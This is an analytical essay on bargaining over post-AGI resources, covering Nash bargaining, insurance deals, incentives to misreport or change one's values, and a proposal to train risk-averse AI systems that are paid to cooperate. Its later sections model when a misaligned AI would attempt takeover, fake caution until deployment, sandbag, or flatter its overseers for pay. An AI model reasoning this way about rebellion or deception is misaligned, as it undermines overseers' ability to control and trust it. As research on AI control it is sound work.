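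Dai used Tom and Eve to raise a puzzle about people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that such people imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do whatever the delegates would decide after bargaining. While the size of the universe was in doubt, the delegates who wanted to fill it with good lives would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in vast ones. Our universe now appears to be one of the small ones, so those delegates should have little say, and a person guided by the parliament should care little about wasted galaxies. Dai still seemed to care, and asked whether people should act as if the delegates had made the deal.

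One reason to honor such deals comes from updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before learning the facts. Dai adds that if trade between theories is forbidden, a person may choose an option that is worse than an alternative according to some theories and better according to none. However, the real Eve would have a claim on Tom because she had risked $100,000 of her own money, whereas nobody took a risk in reliance on the imaginary delegates. It is also unclear which earlier state of ignorance should count, and different states would produce different deals. In a later essay, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and considers other possible sources of value, such as influence over larger universes that might be simulating ours.

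A reader's comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online summary of Forethought's paper, suggests that some agents wouldn't need to make deals in advance. After enough reflection, they might, for example, pay everyone whose house had burned down and collect a little from everyone else, as if everyone had bought insurance. The commenter admits there is no guarantee that all agents will be like this when it first matters. A satiable party that relied on such generosity would be trusting an aggregative winner to give up resources that the winner valued in full.

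### An insurance scheme for nearly everyone

Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people, firms and states should want some insurance against the arrival of superintelligence, because nobody knows when or where it will arrive or who will build it. Most of these actors have rapidly diminishing returns to wealth, so a scheme that redistributed some of the gains would generally benefit them. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power, and suggest guaranteeing individuals some control over their own lives, perhaps through inalienable rights.

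People could try to protect themselves by spreading their investments, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Investors can't buy shares in a secret start-up, a country can't quickly leave its main industry, and the winning technology may already be expensive by the time anyone recognises it. Even a perfectly diversified investor could end up poorer than someone who made one large bet and won.

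The scheme is worth more when the possible outcomes are more extreme. In an example from the appendix to Forethought's paper, two parties with square-root utility each have even odds of getting 100 units or 25, and when one gets 100 the other gets 25. Pooling their resources guarantees each party 62.5 units. Each values the gamble the same as a sure 56.25 units, so the gain is 11%. The two great powers gained fiftyfold because they cared about orders of magnitude and the loser would otherwise be left with almost nothing.

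The argument from ignorance is also weaker for those who expect to win. A power with logarithmic utility and a 99% chance of winning would contribute to a common pool only if the pool guaranteed it most of the resources. Bostrom and colleagues make the related point that if everyone drew someone else's wealth from an urn, the poor would gain on average at the expense of the rich, so only the rich would pay to prevent the draw.

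### Keeping the agreement

Each party to these deals has a reason to break its word once it knows the outcome. No higher authority can hold great powers to an agreement, and Forethought points out that sanctions and a bad reputation matter little to a state that could take nearly everything.

The shapes of the utility curves affect how tempting it would be to defect. If breaking the agreement restarts the contest for 10,000 units, a power with logarithmic utility and 5,000 units would defect only if its chance of winning rose above 92%, whereas one with linear utility and the same share would defect once its chance passed 50%. Under the unequal division that Nash's rule gives them, A would stay in the agreement until its chance of winning passed 86%, and B until its own passed 78%. B's smaller share makes the peace more stable because A has less to gain from a fight.

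In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), rebels and their opponents agree on a division before they know how well armed the rebels will be. Some divisions keep the peace whatever happens, provided the possible change in strength is small enough. If it is too large, every division leaves a chance that one side will be strong enough to prefer war. The less destructive war is, the larger the share each side needs to stay peaceful.

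Forethought considers several ways to make an agreement between great powers hold:

- The powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations. This requires that each can see what the other has and that no single move can be decisive. The technology for a breakaway might be easy to build in secret.
- They could agree on only the next 20 years and then renegotiate. The new terms would reflect whoever had become stronger, and both might race to improve their position before the deadline.
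- Each could hand some control to AI systems designed to enforce the agreement, even against the state that built them. The other side would have to verify that the systems really worked that way.
- They could jointly build an impartial force, run by AI systems, that was strong enough to deter either of them.

The paper is tentative about whether any of this would work, but leans hopeful. Commenting on the summary that finm (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD argued for going further. He or she proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence that gave weight to the values of both, because two rival camps in space might threaten or fight each other. OscarD thought this would also solve the enforcement problem. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence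 until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe.

Private parties can turn to courts, but a court may not enforce a promise of wealth that doesn't exist yet. According to Forethought, the parties' options depend on how people come to own the new resources. If governments auction the stars, as they have auctioned radio frequencies, the parties can stake money they already have and leave it with a third party. If every citizen receives a certificate for a fraction of a star, most future wealth will arrive as a windfall, and common-law courts generally don't recognise the sale of income from a contract that hasn't been made. If nobody can trade the resources, the parties can exchange only political influence over how society uses them.

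### Regret and unwise commitments

Each party expects to gain from these deals when it makes them, but once the outcome is known, at least one usually regrets the deal. In the rich world of the earlier example, the logarithmic B has 70 units when it could have had 100. In the poor world, A has 2 when it could have had 10. The B that needs only 15 units is an exception because it is fully satisfied in either world. When A deals with that B, A regrets the deal only in the poor world.

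Forethought distinguishes this ordinary regret from discovering that a deal was a mistake even given what one knew at the time. People may sell their claims to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many uses for them. Suppose B sold its 85 units because it thought it needed only 15, but its values were linear. The deal would have cut its average holdings from 55 units to 15. People who can no longer earn money by working might never recover from such an error. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with share ownership, quickly sold theirs for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

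The paper proposes several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test showing that they understand the stakes. A court, or an AI model that both sides had agreed on, might later cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when it was made, though it would have to distinguish real mistakes from disappointment with the outcome. To help protect people who had no part in the deal, society might also restrict what the winners could do with their resources, for instance by forbidding them to build weapons.

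Another proposal would let each person stake at most, say, 10% of their eventual claim. This limits the damage from a foolish deal but weakens the insurance. In the example with the satiable B, A could promise only 1 of its 10 units in the poor world, so B's fulfilment there would be 73% instead of 100%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to finm, wondered whether the parties could agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to set the terms fairly. This would avoid many early mistakes. But a satiable party wants insurance against worlds where others hold most of the power, and under this arrangement it might have to rely on those same others to decide what they owe it.

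## Gains from hiding or changing one's values

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. If A must rely on what B tells it, B can gain by claiming to want more than it does. B may get the same result without lying, by sending a bolder negotiator, binding itself to a demand, or changing what it wants.

### Claiming to be linear

Economists study such lies with a distortion game. Each party reports a utility function, Nash's rule divides the resources as if the reports were true, and each party then judges its share by its real utility function. Crawford and Varian (1979) analysed the division of a single good between two parties who may report any concave function. They found, as Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, that each party does best to report a linear function, whatever the other party reports, so both report linear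 functions and each gets half.

This follows from the theorem about risk aversion. Every concave function of B's share is a concave transform of the linear one, so if B reports any other concave function, A gets at least as much as under the linear report.

Suppose A has linear utility and B has square-root utility. If B is honest, it gets a third of the resources and is 58% fulfilled. If B claims to have linear utility, it gets half and is 71% fulfilled, while A's fulfilment drops from 67% to 50%. A can't also claim to be less risk-averse than it is, because its true utility function is already the least concave one it may report. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, works through an example with the same shares and concludes that the game favours the more risk-averse party, which has more room to understate its risk aversion.

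Lying is less attractive if A might find out and walk away, leaving both with nothing. The last column of the table gives the highest probability of discovery at which B would still gain by lying to a linear A.

| B's utility | Fulfilment if honest | Fulfilment if A believes B is linear | Greatest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 58% | 71% | 18% |
| Exponential, k = 5 | 78% | 92% | 15% |
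| Exponential, k = 10 | 89% | 99% | 11% |
| Exponential, k = 100 | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Exponential, k = 1,000 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1% |

The most easily satisfied parties have the least reason to lie, but A would lose the most if they did, almost half of the cosmos when k = 1,000. In that case, A could remove nearly all of B's incentive to lie by doubling the share B gets for being honest from 0.7% to 1.4%, which would leave B about a millionth short of complete fulfilment.

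### Bolder lies

The even split depends on the rule that reports must be concave. Kıbrıs reads this rule as an assumption that everyone knows the parties are risk averse. Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie would claim only risk-averse preferences. In his version the parties may also claim to enjoy gambling, and if their reports don't produce a convex set of feasible utilities, one of them, chosen by coin toss, gets everything.

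This game has many equilibria, and the parties can end up with any efficient division that both truly like at least as much as the coin toss. If A's utility is linear and B's is a square root, B's share could be anything from a quarter to a half. If B's utility instead followed the exponential curve with k = 100, B's share could be as low as 0.69%.

The party that commits first to a reported utility function has an advantage. Nash's rule guarantees each party at least half of the maximum utility it reports. If A reports a function that reaches half of its maximum only when A holds 75% of the resources, A has in effect demanded 75%. If B's utility is the square root of its share, B can do no better than accept the remaining 25%.

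A party can go further by lying about which agreements it prefers to no agreement. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong 2013) shows that a liar who knows the other party's preferences can get any outcome that both prefer to no agreement. The liar declares every other outcome worse than no agreement. For instance, B might say that it would rather have nothing than less than 80% of the galaxies. If both parties lie like this, they usually reach no deal.

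### Several goods

When the parties divide several goods, they can also misreport which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) analysed a game in which two parties report increasing, concave utility functions and propose ways to break ties. His result covers a class of division rules that includes Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. According to Kıbrıs, Sobel assumed that the rule is efficient and symmetric, doesn't depend on the units of utility, and meets a further condition that guarantees each party half of its reported maximum.

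No report is now best against every report the other party might make. But some equilibria resemble a market in which each party starts with half of every good and trades at fixed prices, choosing the bundle it likes best among those it can afford. Sobel proved that any division such a market could reach, given the parties' true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game.

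In these equilibria both parties report linear utility and weight the goods by their market prices. This works because A is guaranteed half of the total value at the prices A reported. B can obtain only bundles that leave A with that half, so A's report acts as a budget for B.

In the earlier example from *Stratified Utopia*, the mundane party cared mostly about nearby resources and the exotic party about distant ones. In the corresponding equilibrium, both claim to value nearby and distant resources equally. Many divisions then tie, and the parties' tie-breaking proposals give each party the kind it really wants. Both reach 99% fulfilment, as they would if honest.

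Misreporting causes no waste in that case, but Kıbrıs warns that it can in general. When two parties trade private goods, a planner could avoid this by allowing only linear reports, since every equilibrium in linear reports matches a market outcome. This remedy can fail for public goods, which both parties enjoy at once, because Kıbrıs constructs division rules under which even linear reports lead to an inefficient equilibrium.

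Nash's rule isn't especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, since Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, finds the same market outcomes among the equilibria of a rule that rescales the parties' utilities and adds them. Anthropelos and Boonen (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining*, let both sides of a reinsurance contract choose how risk averse to appear. In every equilibrium that benefits both, they appear equally risk averse. The cover and the total gain are unaffected, but the premium changes, which changes how the gain is divided.

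### Sending a bolder negotiator

B could instead hire a negotiator who really is less risk averse. If the negotiator's pay is proportional to B's share and the negotiator has linear utility, Nash's rule gives B half. B may not need to search for someone unusually bold. *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?* (Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments in which people tended to be less risk averse when deciding for an anonymous stranger.

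This works only if A knows the negotiator's terms and believes that B won't change them. But B will be tempted to change them. If A offers a third of the resources, a B with square-root utility would rather accept than let its negotiator risk a breakdown by holding out for more. Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, consider a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its contract. Because renegotiation takes time, delegation still commits the seller to some extent, and it always brings gains if the players are patient enough.

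The other side can hire a negotiator too. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, finds that when both sides choose negotiators strategically, one may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. Burtraw (1993), in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, considers negotiators who may misunderstand their instructions. Talks then sometimes fail, and the dispute goes to a procedure such as arbitration. Risk aversion still affects the outcome, though less than in Nash's original model.

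### Binding oneself to a demand

If B could commit to rejecting any offer below half, it would not need to misrepresent its values. This works only if A learns of the commitment before making one of its own and B cannot withdraw it.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how this can go wrong. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. A satiable party has particular reason to avoid such incompatible commitments. With k = 100, B would gain from committing to half only if the chance of incompatible commitments were below about 1%.

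A can also discourage such demands by sometimes refusing them. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* argues that an agent should refuse a deal that gives it less than a fair result would and gives the other side more. A would lose a lot by always refusing, but it only has to refuse often enough that B doesn't gain by demanding too much. If A considers the honest Nash division fair and B demands half, A must refuse slightly more than 18% of the time when B has square-root utility, and slightly more than 1% of the time when B has the exponential curve with k = 100.

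### Changing what one wants

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an artificial general intelligence might change its own utility function to become better at bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail. An AI system trained to have concave utility could have an incentive to do this. The change would influence other agents only if they observed at least part of the system's utility function.

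*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out that people who make threats respond to what they believe about an agent's utility function, whether or not the belief is true. Similarly, in bargaining, if B can pretend to have linear utility and convince A, B gains nothing more by actually adopting it. A real change helps only if A would see through the pretence.

A party that really changes its values can end up worse off by its old ones. Suppose B's curve has k = 100 and B makes its values linear. It then gets half of the resources, which would completely fulfil its old values. But the new B would give up that half for a 51% chance of everything, a gamble worth only 51% by B's old values. In the race for 10,000 units described earlier, a B with linear values would be about as willing to fight as to settle. By B's original logarithmic values, the fight is worth 50% on average, compared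 with 78% for an honest deal.

B can avoid this with a smaller change, by adopting a utility function that rises linearly until B holds half of the resources and then stays flat. B would still get half under Nash's rule, but would have no reason to gamble its share for more. B could also let a successor with linear utility negotiate, and have the successor's values revert once the agreement is final. A would have to believe that the values wouldn't revert earlier, since otherwise A could wait for that to happen before agreeing.

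### Reading values from code and past choices

Armstrong's follow-up, *Lying in negotiations* (2014), suggests that bargainers work out an opponent's true utility function from its source code, history and reactions, and perhaps refuse to trade with anyone who makes this difficult. If A could read B's code perfectly, B could no longer lie about its values, but it could still change them. Readable code would help B prove that the change was real, and would also make binding demands easier to verify.

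To remove the incentive to change, A would need to know B's history as well. A could then bargain as if B still had its original values, and B would gain nothing by changing them. It's clearest which values count as original when B altered itself just before the talks, and less clear when its values developed gradually. Parents may raise an ambitious child for many reasons, and the child's ambition would improve its bargaining position even if none of those reasons concerned bargaining.

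Past choices are weak evidence of B's utility curve if little was at stake, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. A learns more from a choice that determines the division. Suppose A is linear and knows that B is either linear or has the exponential curve with k = 100. A could offer B a choice between a sure 4.6% of the resources and a coin toss for everything. A linear B would take the coin toss, which it values as much as the sure half it would get under Nash's rule. A satiable B would take the sure share, which fulfils its values 99%, compared with an expected 50% from the coin toss, so it gains nothing by pretending to be linear.

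This test is harder to design if B could have many different curves, because B might exaggerate only slightly. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that the only rules fully immune to lying are variants of choosing a dictator at random, and these leave many gains from trade unused.

### Gains from seeming modest

Exaggerating one's appetite doesn't help under every procedure. In Osborne's model of bargainers who hold out until someone concedes, bold people can gain by seeming cautious. Suppose cautious people open with a smaller demand than bold people do. In equilibrium, opponents concede faster to people they think are cautious, so bold people would switch to the smaller demand and wait for the concession.

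The incentive can also reverse under a different division rule. Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) proposes dividing each party's utility by what it would gain from controlling the other's decisions, and maximising the sum. In the discussion, Wei Dai gives the example of Alice and Bob, who start with one unit each. Alice's utility is linear. Bob's is too for his first unit, but it then rises at a ninth of that rate until he has 1.9 units, and stops there. Since Bob could gain at most 0.1 units of utility, the rule multiplies his utility by ten. He then gets 1.9 of the two units, and Alice gets 0.1.

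Another commenter predicted that if people had to use this rule, they would alter their utility functions to attract transfers and look for partners whom the rule would force to give them resources. These efforts would use up a growing share of the resources.

### Does bargaining select for insatiable values?

Whether the smaller share also makes satiable values less common depends on how values spread. If parties choose their values deliberately, those with the most satiable values have little reason to change them, because those values are already almost completely fulfilled. The pressure to change is greatest on parties with moderate wants, such as those with square-root utility.

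Natural selection or competition could work differently, because neither depends on how content a party is. If a party's influence over later generations grows with its resources, one with 0.7% of the cosmos could lose influence even though it is 99.9% fulfilled. A lasting agreement would weaken this effect if the small share were secure and large enough for the party to pass on its values.

Values other than insatiability may also give an advantage. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) studies games in which some players care both about their own payoffs and about how those payoffs compare with others'. Under certain conditions, these players earn more than players who care only about their own payoffs. Competition could therefore favour caring about relative payoffs, even among parties that would otherwise be easy to satisfy.

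The advantage of insatiable values also disappears if everyone acquires them. If A and B both switch from square-root to linear utility, each still gets half. Under their old values, a sure half is worth 71% as much as getting everything, while an even chance of everything is worth 50%. With linear utility, they value the two equally, so they no longer have a reason to prefer the settlement.

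## Training AI systems to be satisfied with little

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, June 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that AI companies train their systems to value each additional unit of resources, such as money or computing power, less than the last. A bargainer might do the reverse, making its values linear to gain strength. If an AI system trained this way turned out to be misaligned, with goals its developers didn't intend, it would tend to prefer a small, dependable payment to a risky bid for control.

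### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its developers would modify it or shut it down if they noticed this goal, so it has little to lose by rebelling. A promise of payment would give it something to lose. But suppose it is neutral about risk, can turn every unit of resources into one more paperclip, and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from rebelling, the developers would have to offer it more than half of the universe. Most of the cosmos would then become paperclips, the AI might soon be able to seize the rest, and it might not believe so large a promise.

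A risk-averse AI would settle for much less. The kind that Thornley and MacAskill have in mind would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. This is the exponential curve of earlier examples, with α in the role of k. In their main example α is 0.01.

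Suppose that a failed rebellion would leave this AI with nothing, and that a successful one would bring it so much wealth that its utility would be almost exactly 1. Suppose also that it sees only a 51% chance that the developers will keep their word. It prefers to cooperate for a payment of x if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true once x exceeds about $393. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much. For an AI that produces 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, this comes to 1.2 cents per million tokens, about a thousandth of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. Copies of the AI may not care about money that goes to other copies, so Thornley and MacAskill would pay each one.

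If the AI expects payment with probability p and would win a rebellion with probability q, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)). The table shows this threshold when q is 50%, with an AI that has square-root utility for comparison.

| AI's confidence in receiving payment | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $70 | $0.7 million | 26% of the universe |
| 90% | $81 | $0.8 million | 31% of the universe |
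| 51% | $393 | $3.9 million | 96% of the universe |
| 50% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

Concavity alone is therefore not enough to make an AI settle for a small payment. Square-root utility is concave but has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can always outweigh a modest payment. The exponential curve has a ceiling, and once a payment brings the AI close to it, even the whole universe would add little to the AI's utility.

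These are the smallest payments the AI would accept. Nash's rule would give it more, because the rule also gives the AI part of the gain from avoiding a conflict. Suppose resources worth 10^15 dollars are at stake, humanity values them linearly, and each side would have an even chance of winning everything. An AI with α = 0.01 that fully trusted its developers would accept $70. Nash's rule would give it about $3,000, and only about $6,400 even if the stakes rose to 10^30 dollars.

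### Why constant absolute risk aversion

This curve describes what economists call constant absolute risk aversion, which means that an agent's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. An extra million dollars multiplies the term e^(−αw) by the same factor in every outcome, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. Unlike the logarithmic party in the earlier examples, an AI with this attitude would accept the same gambles with $1 million in the bank as with $1.

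The same property makes the attitude easier to train. Trainers can work out which of two gambles the AI should choose without knowing how much it thinks it owns, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts its copies' money as its own.

Thornley and MacAskill admit that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but they can't find a flaw that would push even a clever AI to abandon this preference. It fits expected utility theory, so nobody could lead the AI through a series of trades that each looked good to it but together left it poorer. Many risk-averse agents would start acting as if they were risk-neutral when they, or many copies of them, faced the same kind of gamble repeatedly. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion wouldn't, because if it rejects each of several independent gambles, it also rejects the whole set.

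A wide range of values for α can work. If α is too high, the AI may prefer a small theft to cooperating. Given a choice between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of stealing $10, an AI with α = 0.01 cooperates, but one with α above about 0.07 would steal. An AI with α = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000 or so, but $3.9 million would still buy its cooperation. That is equivalent to a wage of about $1,000 a day, and Thornley and MacAskill expect a day of superintelligent labour to be worth far more.

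### What the payments could buy

An AI that is cautious with its own money can still take risks with other people's. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and Thornley and MacAskill think developers could pay AI systems in a similar way.

Payment might also stop a misaligned AI from deliberately underperforming. Suppose solving a safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to solve it, while the AI with α = 0.01 would accept $1.99. Developers could also try to learn an AI's real goal by giving it money to spend as it liked and seeing what it bought, such as paperclips.

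Some work is hard to judge when the AI delivers it, and alignment research is the most important example. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Steven Byrnes argues that an AI paid when people accept its plans would tell them whatever they wanted to hear. In response, Thornley proposes paying the wage whether or not people accept the plan, and adding a bonus years later if the work proves good.

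But the ceiling on the AI's utility limits how much a bonus can motivate it. A secure $500 already gives the AI 99.3% of its maximum utility, so even an enormous bonus could add at most 0.7 percentage points. If honest advice raised the risk of losing the $500 by more than that, the AI would do better to flatter its employers.

### Training methods

Developers could include risk aversion in the document that describes a model's intended character, or train the model on examples of cautious choices. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest two methods that use real money. In one, the AI chooses between gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and keeps what it wins. Training reinforces the choices that match the intended degree of risk aversion.

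The other method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards for doing tasks well. Equal rewards come with payments that add equal amounts of utility. If each success is worth a tenth of the maximum utility and α is 0.01, the first success pays $10.54 and the ninth pays $69.31. An AI that learns to earn the highest average reward also learns to treat its earnings according to the utility curve. The method works only where more than two results are possible, since an AI that can only pass or fail would maximise its chance of passing whatever its attitude to risk.

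No developer can safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize control. Thornley and MacAskill would train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes of up to $100,000, which is still far smaller than what an AI could gain by seizing control.

### Experiments in 2026

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to immense ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then offered it a safe "Cooperate" option alongside far riskier options with astronomical prizes. The model chose the safe option 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training on worked examples. The rate was 52% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers instead adjusted its internal activity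 as it ran.

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, with similar results for other models. Zhang and colleagues found that it also carried over partly to gambles with computing time, human lives and a user's money, and that the training did not significantly harm general ability. But a safeguard that fails about three times in ten is poor, and they describe reliable generalisation as an open problem.

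Later in the year, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to teach the disposition itself in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to respond as they would if given one. None of the training questions used the benchmark's format, a menu of options with stated probabilities.

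Further tests changed the format, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or by making the model act through a software tool. On these tests, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, while versions trained on the benchmark's own format did so between 46% and 57% of the time. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well as character training or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles close to the intended threshold.

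All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. If that preference extended to wages, the scheme would be more expensive. At a discount rate of 50% a year instead of 10%, a wage with a present value of $394 would have to be 54 cents a day instead of 11, and a bonus due in five years would have to be about $3,000 instead of $633.

Ordinary training may already make models somewhat cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty increases risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The 2% starting rate in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that such caution has little effect when the prizes are astronomical.

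The benchmark asks models what they would choose in imaginary situations. A system that knew it was facing a real opportunity might choose differently.

### Systems that expect to win

If an AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay it, no payment is large enough to stop it from rebelling. For an AI with α = 0.01, trust matters far more than the size of the payment once the payment exceeds a few hundred dollars. If it were certain of receiving a salary worth $800, it would have 99.97% of its maximum utility, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than that. If it thought it had only a 51% chance of being paid, a 51% chance of success would be enough.

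Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme wouldn't restrain an extremely powerful system. They hope to use it on the weaker systems that come first, including earlier versions of the same system that are still in training. Developers could pay these weaker systems to reveal their goals, find security flaws, monitor other AIs and help align their successors.

Alex Mallen, commenting on LessWrong, worries that the scheme might only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed. He thinks it could be a good backup if misaligned systems seem likely, their chance of taking over is below about 80%, and nobody can pause development. Thornley agrees that it is a failsafe and that developers should first aim for good values.

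### Whether the training would hold

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Risk-Averse AIs* was posted, finds it strange to expect that developers will be able to make a superintelligence risk-averse but unable to stop it from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. Thornley and MacAskill argue in the paper that risk aversion is an easier target because it is compatible with almost any final goal, trainers can calculate the correct choice exactly, and models may learn it quickly. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make the model GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

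An AI that already had ambitious goals and understood its situation could fake caution until its developers deployed it. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before an AI reaches that stage. But in the LessWrong discussion, Thornley says he isn't confident that a severely misaligned AI would stay cautious in situations very unlike its training. Another participant suggests that such an AI might become too cautious to accept any deals.

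### Losing early warnings

A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover with a small chance of success, fail, and alert the world. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argues that such failures could reduce the overall danger, whereas risk-averse systems might behave well until a later AI took over. Thornley replies that an AI might not try unless its chance of success were above 1%, which is a lot to risk for a warning. People could also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction or one company's mistake.

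A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raised the same worry, and the reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. Thornley suggests that anyone with access to the AI could give it money, tell it to donate to a particular charity, and watch it spend the money on something else. The commenter still expects people to take a failed coup much more seriously than evidence from a deal, but would probably prefer risk-averse systems overall.

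### Threats and rivals

The recommended curve has an upper limit but no lower limit. If the AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones equally, it would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. In the earlier examples, this combination of satiable goods and unlimited bads left B very vulnerable to threats. It could also give an AI a reason to seize control to prevent a catastrophe.

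Thornley and MacAskill reply that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Making its first 394 blue paperclips reduces the disutility of a catastrophe by 98%. In their example, a successful rebellion would remove a 20% risk of catastrophe. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success leaves a 10% risk of an unsoftened catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% risk of an unsoftened catastrophe and a 10.2% risk of a softened one, and the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

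This concern for the worst case could still be dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill advise against giving such a curve to an AI whose only goal is human welfare, because it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse.

On LessWrong, Wei Dai asks what the AI would do if a foreign power threatened to destroy it, or to fill space with red paperclips, unless it secretly helped that power to take over. Thornley thinks the developers would usually have the advantage. They can observe the AI closely, stop its pay and build a record of keeping promises, whereas the foreign power's message might be a test. Once both offers reach about $500, a rival can't make up for a lack of credibility by promising more.

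Dai also points out that rivals could make extra resources valuable again. If an AI expected a war with aliens who wanted red paperclips, resources might be nearly useless to it until it had enough for a real chance of winning, and extremely valuable around that point. Thornley agrees that this would follow if winning were the only way to make the outcome less bad. But he thinks winning is unlikely to be the only way, and that even a small chance of improving the outcome by other means would make the AI cautious again. So an AI's attitude to resources depends partly on what it believes it can do with them, and training can't determine all of those beliefs in advance.

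### What developers would owe such a system

Thornley and MacAskill would pay AI systems tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly for practical reasons. Developers may misjudge an AI's risk aversion, its trust in them or its confidence that a rebellion would succeed, and a real AI won't follow the formula exactly. Overpaying an aligned AI would also cost little, because it would probably spend the money on things its developers value. They add that a higher salary may be morally right, because future AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake.

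A higher salary would hardly help the AI by its own preferences, though. A secure $394 gives it 98% of its maximum utility, and everything beyond $800 adds only 0.03 percentage points. The moral case for paying more is stronger if the AI's welfare doesn't follow the preferences it was trained to have, if workers deserve a fair return even when they would accept less, or if training may not have produced the intended preferences. If α were 0.000001, for example, $394 would provide only 0.04% of the maximum.

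Different personalities could also lead an AI to want little. Thornley and MacAskill list unambitious, timid, easily satisfied and regretful personalities among those that risk-aversion training might produce. A contented AI and a frightened one might accept the same wage, but if they have feelings, the frightened one could have a much worse life. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether we should be comfortable having created such agents. Tests of how an AI chooses between gambles can't settle that question, because they don't show why it is cautious.

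In the earlier examples, B's values were already formed. Here one side shapes the other's values and then benefits from the weak bargaining position they create. The objection is strongest if a company takes a system that already values resources linearly and trains it to be satisfied with little. A deal that rates 98% by the new values would be almost worthless by the old ones. If the training comes before the AI has any lasting goals, there may be no earlier values for the training to go against. The half of the universe that a linear AI could demand also doesn't show what it deserves, because that share reflects its power to threaten a coup.

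One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compares the scheme to paying workers well enough that they are less likely than slaves to rebel. Dai compares it to seizing an object that a scientist treasures and making the scientist work to keep it safe. Thornley himself compares the AI to an employee whose salary satisfies nearly every want and who will lose the job if caught undermining the employer. But an employee can resign and work elsewhere, whereas the AI's developers would control its income, much of what it knows and whether it continues to run. Its agreement to their terms is therefore weak evidence that the terms are fair.

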